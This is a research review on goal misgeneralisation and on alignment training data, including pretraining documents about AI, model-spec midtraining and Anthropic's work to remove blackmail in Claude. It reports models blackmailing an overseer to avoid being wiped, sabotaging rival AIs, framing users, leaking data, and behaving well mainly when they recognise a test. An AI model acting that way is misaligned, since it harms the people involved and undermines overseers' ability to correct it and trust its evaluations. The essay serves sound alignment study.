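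A large absolute number of distinguishing levels did not prevent this. The training settings imply about 1.6 million levels per run in the two cheese games, if each of the 256 parallel copies of the game started a new level every round. At an α of 1%, about 16,000 of those levels would have been distinguishing, but the agents in Cheese in the Corner still went to the corner. Much longer training made random sampling only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, an improvement in the direction expected with a smaller ε.

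The regret-based methods usually did better than random sampling because they trained on distinguishing levels much more often. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded at an α of 1%, and some at lower values. The best method was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by using a separate program to solve every maze. This method was robust in all three games at every value of α above zero.

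Few real tasks have a program that can calculate the best possible score. The researchers therefore also tested a more realistic method, which estimated that score as the highest the agent had ever achieved on a level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely did well by chance on levels with only three chests, so this estimate was too low and the method underestimated the agent's regret. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than random sampling.

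Regret-based training also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find, and it could not succeed in the main experiments when there were none. In a further experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL could then create distinguishing levels itself, and it succeeded even when α was zero. But this required the researchers to make those features editable.

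When the researchers put the cheese in 122 different places in one maze, some agents that did well on average still failed in a few of them. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train. The 10% and 1% thresholds probably mean little outside these games because they depend on the games' design. In Cheese on a Dish, for example, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position to make it more likely to learn the proxy.

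The approach assumes that developers can train on distinguishing cases once they find them, and that the reward in those cases is correct. A method that trains more on unusual cases will also train more on any mistakes in their rewards. This problem arises for language models when training rewards the wrong behaviour.

### A missing case in a language model's prompt

The Gopher model that responded to 6 + 2 with "What's 6?" is a small example of the same problem in language. Every sample dialogue in its prompt had two unknowns, so none of them distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one.

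Shah and colleagues tested Gopher with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. It generalised correctly to sums with one and three unknowns, although the prompt contained no examples of either, so an unfamiliar number of unknowns was not enough to cause the failure. Gopher failed only on sums with no unknowns, the one case where asking only for missing values differs from always asking at least one question.

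The prompt also began with an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, and Gopher still asked redundant questions, so stating the intended rule did not override the pattern in the examples. Adding a few sums without unknowns would be the obvious remedy, but Shah and colleagues don't report trying it. Their experiment used an older model and gave it examples in a prompt rather than training it further, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often current models fail this way.

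Both of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumptions would hold in this example, because it is easy to write a sum with no unknowns and everyone agrees on the right response. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for more complicated behaviour. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, leaving little to distinguish always being informative from being informative only when harmless. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. Adding harmful questions to the training would help if the problem was that there were too few, but would make it worse if the raters preferred harmful answers.

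Minimax regret would also be hard to apply to a general assistant. The adversary would need to be able to generate any conversation that might occur in deployment, and the developer would need to know how good the best possible response to each one would be.

### Whether training can cover every situation

If goal misgeneralisation happens because the training data lacks cases that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, developers could try to include as many of those cases as possible. In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), Herd argues for doing this when training AI systems to have good goals, by adding more kinds of decision and presenting them in more varied contexts.

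The decisions Herd has in mind include whether to escape human control and whether to influence people towards a world they would prefer. In one of his scenarios, a user argues persuasively that the model must copy its own parameters out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. Herd argues that developers should train models on such decisions directly instead of hoping that good behaviour in small tasks will carry over. He thinks including a small proportion of these examples would be inexpensive, which is consistent with the CoinRun result, where placing coins randomly in 2% of levels helped greatly.

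Herd compares this with teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines has a fair chance of recognising one with four. It is more likely to fail on a fork with two tines, or on a wooden fork seen from below through a glass table. He thinks expecting a trained chatbot to behave well if it gained control of the world would be like expecting the network to recognise these less familiar forks.

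Shah and colleagues also recommend more diverse training data, but they doubt that developers can anticipate all the diversity that matters. Some features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and a model's goal may come to depend on any of them. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. The user always met her friends in restaurants, so booking a restaurant was the same task as arranging to meet where she preferred. When the pandemic starts and she asks for a video call, the assistant might try to persuade her to meet in a restaurant anyway.

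Other features that could stay fixed include the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap clean water. Even in image classification, which is far simpler, developers have missed relevant variation. One system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

These two arguments are mostly about different failures. Herd's examples are dangerous decisions that researchers can already name, and developers have little excuse for leaving them out of training. The pandemic is a feature that nobody thought to vary. A developer could easily write conversations set during a pandemic, but only after recognising that it might matter. Similarly, in the maze experiments, ACCEL could find new distinguishing levels only if the researchers had allowed it to move the cheese.

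Training doesn't need to include every possible case of a feature that developers vary. The CoinRun agent trained with coins in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. This shows that an agent can generalise to new positions after seeing several, but not that it would generalise to a change in a feature that stayed the same throughout training.

Broader training can also introduce a new fixed feature if all the added scenarios are recognisable as tests. A commenter on Herd's post claimed that Anthropic had already tried similar training with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it made the model more likely to recognise when it was being tested. Herd accepted this and called it bad news. If a model can tell staged scenarios from real ones, it could learn to behave well only when tested and still behave correctly in every staged scenario. Adding more staged scenarios would then not distinguish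 this proxy from the intended goal. Herd suggests that more diverse contexts might make the scenarios harder to recognise, but isn't sure how much this would help.

Another commenter asked how anyone could identify the relevant dimensions in text. In a maze, a developer can list the positions of the cheese, but there is no comparable list of the ways conversations can vary. Herd said he didn't know. As an example, he said training might reinforce honesty only when someone can check.

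Herd also warns that the new examples could conflict with the rest of training. Suppose a developer trained a system to seek power ruthlessly, then added examples in which it concluded that it was a helpful assistant. If the system were good at reasoning, he would expect it to decide that those conclusions were wrong. The added examples would distinguish the intended goal from others, but they might influence the system less than everything else it had learned.

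Developers could instead wait for missing cases to turn up in deployment and then train on them, but this works only if the first failure is reversible. Shah and colleagues tested something similar with an agent that never stopped learning. It earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The agent first learned to chop as fast as it could and destroyed nearly all the trees. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees standing. But when the researchers changed the game so that trees could not regrow once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

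Shah and colleagues suggest another approach that doesn't require developers to foresee each situation. Developers could train several models that all fit the data, and have the system ask a human whenever the models disagree. In the pandemic example, one model might book a restaurant while another arranged a video call, so the system would ask the user. This would fail if all the models had learned the same proxy, and a system that required unanimous agreement might ask for help too often to be useful.

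## Documents about AI behaviour in pretraining

A developer can't stage every situation in which a language model might pursue the wrong goal, but describing such situations in writing is much easier. Pretraining text already includes a lot about how AI systems behave, from film plots in which a computer turns on its crew to research papers on deception. A model that learns to predict this text may behave like the AIs in it when a user addresses it as an AI. When this leads the model to act against its developers' intentions, researchers call it self-fulfilling misalignment.

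### Four models trained on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test's format.

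The researchers trained four models, the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace them. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

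For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by avoiding a shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the model's own.

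The researchers generated thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. In each document an AI faces a similar situation and takes one of the two actions, and the text explains why it avoided the other. The documents took many forms, including news stories, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

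| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI helped as much on questions they didn't match as on questions they did, so the model had not simply memorised an answer to each scenario. The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on matching questions and none on the others.

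A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, and the model trained on ordinary text was not far from that. It also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position over the other. Some of its misaligned choices may therefore have come from failing to understand the question, a capability failure, rather than from an inclination towards self-preservation. But guessing can't explain a score of 9%.

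The filtering result is also hard to interpret because the filter removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, including neutral articles as well as stories about evil robots. The drop in misaligned choices from 45% to 31% may therefore not be due to removing negative portrayals alone. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing the whole subject did. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had hardly ever encountered an AI facing a high-stakes decision.

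### What survived post-training

The researchers then post-trained every model on the same 2.15 million conversations for SFT and about 270,000 response pairs for preference tuning. They also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the end. These versions received about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the versions that received them throughout.

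The table covers the questions with matching documents. After post-training, the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Documents added to ordinary text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned AI, at the very end | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
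| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI, at the very end | 74% | 43% |

The benefit of the aligned-AI documents clearly remained after post-training. Without the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the gap was a little smaller, at 13% against 35%, and the aligned model got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this decline to the safety examples, which were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, while the test is about deception and seeking power.

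Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout ended up better than the one trained on none, at 21% against 34%, while the models trained on them late ended up worse. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may also have contributed.

The 34% baseline is weak. Tice and colleagues gave the same test, with the same prompt, to OLMo-2 7B, a published model of similar size that had not trained on their documents. It chose the misaligned action 8% of the time. OLMo-2 also averaged 64% on general benchmarks, against 45% for the model that received aligned-AI documents throughout. A developer with a better training pipeline might therefore gain less from the documents, at least on this test.

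The documents also did not protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, each began to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure when the harmful training was reward hacking.

### How close the documents are to the test

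The textbook questions had no matching documents, but they are OOD only in a narrow sense, because the same model wrote them in the same format about many of the same risks. The two-option format also makes the test easier than a real decision, because one option is the good action and the model only has to recognise it. An AI agent would have to notice the dilemma and think of the good action itself. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their models were too small for realistic tests of agents.

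Another of their experiments suggests how much the closeness matters. They replaced the scenario documents with fiction about good AIs. One set was classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. This set had about 880 million tokens, more than the scenario documents used in midtraining, but it reduced misaligned choices much less.

Tice and colleagues say the main reason for the difference may be that the scenario documents were similar to the test questions. Another possible reason is that novels consist mostly of plot and scenery. Either way, a large amount of text about virtuous AIs was not enough for a model of this size. The documents worked best when they covered the kinds of decision in the test, which is close to what Herd recommends for training examples.

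### The same cheese examples, two different values

Documents can also change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using conversations about cheese. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. In their method, the model first trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

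In the cheese conversations, the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The conversations were consistent with preferring cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or for no deeper reason. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations.

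The two copies gave different answers on subjects other than cheese. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The conversations therefore strengthened a value without specifying it, and the documents determined which value that was.

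Li and colleagues added no distinguishing cases to the fine-tuning data, such as a conversation about an expensive American cheese, which would have been like a CoinRun level with the coin moved. They left the demonstrations ambiguous and supplied the reason for them in another kind of data.

This is good evidence that demonstrations can fit more than one goal, and that explanatory text can determine which one a model learns. But a preference for affordable things is harmless and conflicts with little else that a model learns, so a goal such as accepting its own replacement may be harder to teach.

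### An email agent that learns it may be replaced

Li and colleagues tested that kind of goal with a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that gives a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. The model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

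The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges with no emails or tools, so the evaluation was very different from them.

Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with worked reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Adding the documents therefore lowered the rate by a further 43 percentage points in the older model and 7 in the newer one.

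More fine-tuning examples could partly replace the documents. The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. For Qwen2.5-32B, adding the documents gave about the same result as using 40 times as many examples. For Qwen3-32B trained with worked reasoning, it was equivalent to using only ten times as many, and with the most examples the rate was close to zero with or without documents. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

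The email experiments in *Model Spec Midtraining* started from models that had already been trained as assistants, one of the researchers explained on LessWrong. The method is normally applied before that stage, as it was in the cheese experiment. The email results therefore show that documents can correct an existing assistant, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when the documents come first and full post-training follows.

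### Examples that conflict with the documents

Fine-tuning data are rarely as perfectly ambiguous as the cheese conversations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a few examples favour the wrong goal. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can either follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, or hire the cheapest crew.

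They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice of crew was also the cheapest. On new assignments where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The same model, trained instead on documents about profit-seeking clerks, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So far, these results agree with the cheese experiment.

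The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the other goal. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. A small share of distinguishing cases, which had helped a lot in CoinRun, did a lot of harm here because the cases favoured the wrong goal. A developer who relies on documents has to make sure the later fine-tuning examples don't contradict them.

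The charter model stopped following the charter but still described and endorsed it in conversation. An evaluation made up only of questions about the model's values would have missed the change. A team at Google DeepMind noticed a similar gap when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the character it wanted the model to have. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

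The later results at Google DeepMind were better. Fine-tuning on model-written conversations improved behaviour on all four of its OOD safety tests, and the documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning. But the team spent many weeks getting no benefit from documents, and some versions lost general abilities. The conversations also caused problems. In one early dataset, the assistant kept asking users to clarify vague requests, and the trained model then asked for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few cases in which asking was the wrong response. Gopher, a far less capable model, made a similar mistake with 6 + 2.

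The type of post-training also matters. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first, the documents' effect on charter-following shrank from 34 percentage points to 8 when Baines and colleagues replaced SFT with RL on the same ambiguous assignments. They also cite research at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Tice and colleagues did not test RL, so their finding that the benefit persists may not apply to the way developers now train their largest models.

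Baines and colleagues ran their main experiments in one fictional setting, mostly with one run per condition, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the published ones. Their results are still good evidence against treating documents as a substitute for getting the fine-tuning examples right.

### Documents compared with question-and-answer pairs

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether documents influence a model's values more effectively than demonstrations of the same values. They chose compassion for animals, which ordinary safety training mostly ignores. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports in which concern for animal welfare led to good outcomes, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

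Both copies then answered 26 new questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and urban planning, and another model graded the answers. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%, even though the test was also in question-and-answer form.

Most of the gap disappeared after a little ordinary training. After 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which was not a significant difference. Tice and colleagues found that the effect persisted much more, perhaps because they trained on documents before the model became an assistant, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a finished assistant.

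The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The documents were much longer than the questions and answers, and the question-and-answer copy was trained only on the answers. The document copy therefore learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the other copy's 0.19 million. The grader may also have been biased. It was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had also written the documents, and in a separate experiment its documents led to higher scores than documents by Grok or Claude. It could have written better documents, or it could have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

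### Volume, diversity or content

The animal experiment is at least evidence against diversity as the explanation, because the documents were less varied than the question-and-answer pairs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" in the documents, which were about twice as similar to one another as the pairs were. But because the two datasets differed so much in volume, we can't tell whether the repetition helped or merely did no harm.

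The amount of data explains little of the result in *Alignment Pretraining*. After post-training, and with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, models that received 500 million tokens of aligned-AI documents at the very end did as well as models that received eleven times as much throughout. Baines and colleagues likewise found that large changes in the number of document tokens affected behaviour less than small changes in the fine-tuning examples did.

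The evidence that content matters is stronger. Tice and colleagues' aligned and misaligned documents were similar in number and form and covered the same situations, but they described opposite decisions and led to rates of 9% and 51%. In the cheese experiment, the explanation alone determined which value the model learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants raised scores more than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. None of these experiments varied the number of situations while holding content and volume fixed, so diversity may still help.

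Content can help in two ways, by covering more situations or by giving reasons that apply to situations it doesn't cover. Li and colleagues compared these by expanding a spec of five rules into two longer versions of equal length, one with many more detailed rules and the other with explanations of the original five. Both versions reduced misaligned behaviour in the email evaluation, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the original rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations.

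Baines and colleagues' results are less encouraging for situations that the examples leave out. They fine-tuned models on assignments that demonstrated five parts of the charter, while only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air applied those two parts 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank in both models when the researchers also removed worked examples of the two parts from the documents and left only descriptions. Much of the documents' benefit therefore came from worked examples, which a developer can write only for situations that someone has thought of.

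## Anthropic's attempt to train out blackmail in Claude

Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, covered conversation well but included almost no examples of a model acting on its own with tools such as email. In tests of such situations, the models sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares the training data that Anthropic tried as a remedy.

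### The honeypot evaluations

In the best-known scenario, the model works as an email agent at a fictional company and is told to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that Kyle, who has authority over the system, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research.

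Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on that model's testing before release, describes two further scenarios. In one, the model can sabotage a competing AI's research. In the other, it can frame a user for serious crimes to gain wealth or power.

The models interpreted the emails correctly and worked out what would put pressure on Kyle, so these were not capability failures. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical, then concluded that their goal justified it. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, with one complication: the prompt supplied the goal that the models put first.

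### Why safety training in chat did not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, the behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training for capabilities, or the safety training might have had a gap. They think the gap is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training was chat without tools, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs. In their view, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

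Two results support this account. On the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour more to a character called Claude than to AI agents in general. The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training, focused on alignment data, on a model from the smaller Haiku class. Misaligned behaviour declined only slightly before levelling off, as one would expect if the data had little bearing on the scenarios.

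The evidence against the second explanation, that RL caused the problem, is weaker. The researchers point out that models became better behaved during RL, but they used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so the result can't rule out a contribution from RL on coding or other capabilities.

### Refusals compared with reasons

The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats can sabotage a rival system before a trial that decides which of them gets the work. They collected the model's responses and used another model to remove any in which it chose the unethical option. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

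In every transcript, pursuing the goal at any cost and behaving ethically required different actions, so each one was a distinguishing case. A small share of such cases had helped a lot in CoinRun, but here a whole dataset of them cut the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three honeypots only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model, which scores answers during Anthropic's RL, was even less effective.

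The researchers then tried to improve the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed it before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. As before, they kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted, but now it was more likely to discuss its values and explain why the unethical option was wrong.

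| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasoning in these transcripts was part of the visible response. The researchers had switched off extended thinking, in which Claude reasons privately before answering.

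One likely reason the plain refusals had so little effect is that they were samples of the model's own behaviour, so training on them mostly repeated what it already did in most cases. A refusal without reasons is also ambiguous, because an assistant that carries on with its assigned work may have rejected sabotage or may have ignored the opportunity. A stated reason removes some of that ambiguity, as the explanations in *Model Spec Midtraining* did for preferences about cheese.

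*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar weakness in filtering. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of tool use made it more likely to leak confidential information, and removing the harmful actions from the transcripts did not meaningfully reduce the problem.

### Advice to people facing dilemmas

In Kutasov and colleagues' "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The 10% limit exists because an automated response once cut off power to 47,000 customers, but attackers have started to exploit the delay that approval causes. The assistant declines to choose a number, because people who know the grid should decide. It suggests automating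 the measures that are easy to reverse and finding ways to speed up approval for the rest.

The assistant in this conversation has no tools to use and nothing to gain, so the data look very different from the honeypots. Yet 3 million tokens of advice reduced misaligned behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of similar scenarios with ethical reasoning. The researchers produced the advice in six steps:

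1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long description of how the model should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and rewrote it, for example to remove details that a real user wouldn't give.
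5. Claude responded, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to match it more closely.

The researchers then left out individual steps. Without step 4, misaligned behaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%.

That is close to the untrained model's 22% and worse than the 15% from plain refusals. Moving the dilemma from the assistant to the user therefore did very little by itself, and the benefit depended on what the assistant's answers contained.

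### Separating quality from volume and diversity

The amount of data can't explain these results, since 3 million tokens of advice worked far better than ten times as many tokens of plain refusals. The researchers also cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each and found similar results. More data of the same kind did help, as the drop from 3% to 1% shows.

The best evidence that quality matters is that the rate rose from 1% to 19% without the final rewrite. The users' questions came from the same pipeline, and only the treatment of the answers differed. But rewriting an answer could add ethical reasoning, bring its advice closer to the constitution or simply make it longer, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test these effects separately.

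It is less clear whether diversity helped. The advice pipeline derives many principles from the constitution and invents several types of problem for each, while the honeypots all follow roughly the same plot, so the advice data may have covered a wider range of situations. But the researchers don't report training on fewer situations with equally good answers, or putting the honeypot responses through the same constitution-based rewrite. The advice data's 28-fold advantage in efficiency could therefore come from better answers, more varied situations or both.

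### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught principles, so they tried teaching the constitution more directly through synthetic document training. They asked Claude for about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and then for several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for being sceptical about AI progress. Claude wrote several documents for each subtype, another instance revised them, and a final check removed those that didn't fit the constitution. Some documents criticised the constitution, but none was supposed to show Claude violating it.

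For these experiments, the researchers started with a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on the documents, and then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. The model chose blackmail 65% of the time without the documents and 19% of the time with a large set of constitution documents and an emphasis on positive stories about AI. The 19% figure covers only blackmail and comes from a model with much less post-training than Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't comparable with the 3% for that model.

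The blackmail rate was still falling as the dataset approached 350 million tokens. The larger datasets had a slightly different mix of documents, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. When they converted documents into questions and answers, models learned the facts in the constitution less well. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

The stories resemble the test less than any other part of this training does. One set had about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, in which AI characters set boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The narration described their thoughts as well as their actions. Although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail, adding them to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological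 theme mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

Stories can also make an assistant behave worse. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning Kimi K2.6 on stories about sabotage. When users were rude, the model gave harmful advice in 5.0% of tests after training on none of these stories, 18.6% after 100, and 59.9% after 2,000. The rates stayed low when users were polite. This supports the idea that fiction can shape an assistant's behaviour, but also shows that the effect can be limited to particular circumstances.

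Anthropic's documents had a similar limitation. Models trained on them learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it, and gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

### Whether the improvement survives RL

To test whether the documents' effect lasts through RL, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were trained on constitution documents and then on either generic examples, high-quality examples of harmlessness, or answers about the model's values. All four then went through RL in environments meant to teach harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start of RL continued to behave better throughout.

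Korbak and colleagues got less encouraging results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. They trained a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, then used SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. On most chat tests, the model behaved about as well as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. On tests of agents, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents. Blackmail was a partial exception, since the model trained on documents about aligned AIs did better than the other two.

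The two results are compatible because they came from different documents and different RL. Tice and colleagues' documents were not based on a constitution and included no stories about psychological health. Anthropic's RL pushed the model in the same direction as its documents, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Anthropic has used its documents in production models since Opus 4.5. Those models also had other kinds of RL, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the documents, so it is unclear how much of the documents' effect survives a long period of RL for capabilities.

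### Tools that the task does not need

Another experiment tested more varied RL environments. The original safety environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a user's harmful request and little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests and added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances in which the harmful request might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful, and a human was always present in the conversation, so the environments still didn't resemble the honeypots.

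The researchers trained one model on the simple environments and others on mixtures that included the augmented ones. Honeypot scores improved faster with the augmented environments. The results section calls this effect small but significant, which is a safer claim than the introduction's statement that the training "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment.

This is a more direct test of diversity than the comparison between advice and honeypots, because the underlying requests stayed the same. The result also fits the researchers' diagnosis. If every safety example is a chat without tools, a model can learn to behave well only in such chats. Mentioning an irrelevant tool in the training examples is enough to break that pattern. But the new system prompts were also more complex and sometimes argued for doing harm, so the improvement could have come from harder cases as well as more varied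 ones.

### The warning from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used a simpler method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, training it on synthetic honeypots similar to those in its test suite. The model then took deceptive actions only twice across about 52,000 prompts from that suite. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models did.

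On its own, this comparison is weak evidence about training data, because the models differ in many other ways. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better controlled. The researchers tested versions of that model using an older form of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one model simulates a wide range of situations to look for bad behaviour. The version trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score. It beat both versions trained on scenarios similar to the honeypots, even though one of those had done equally well on the honeypots themselves. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training close to a test can hide a broader problem, because it improves the score that was supposed to reveal the problem.

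During training, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of its alignment, and during the evaluation it was much more likely than earlier models to consider that possibility. Anthropic also found that internal patterns associated with fake or fictional content had become stronger on the honeypots. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. It still did no worse than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, so recognising the tests explains only part of the improvement.

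Herd's concern that models would learn to recognise staged scenarios therefore has some support. The advice data have the advantage of not repeating the test's scenario.

The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was the other model trained on the synthetic honeypots. In its system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic said it was withholding the full results because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests. Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

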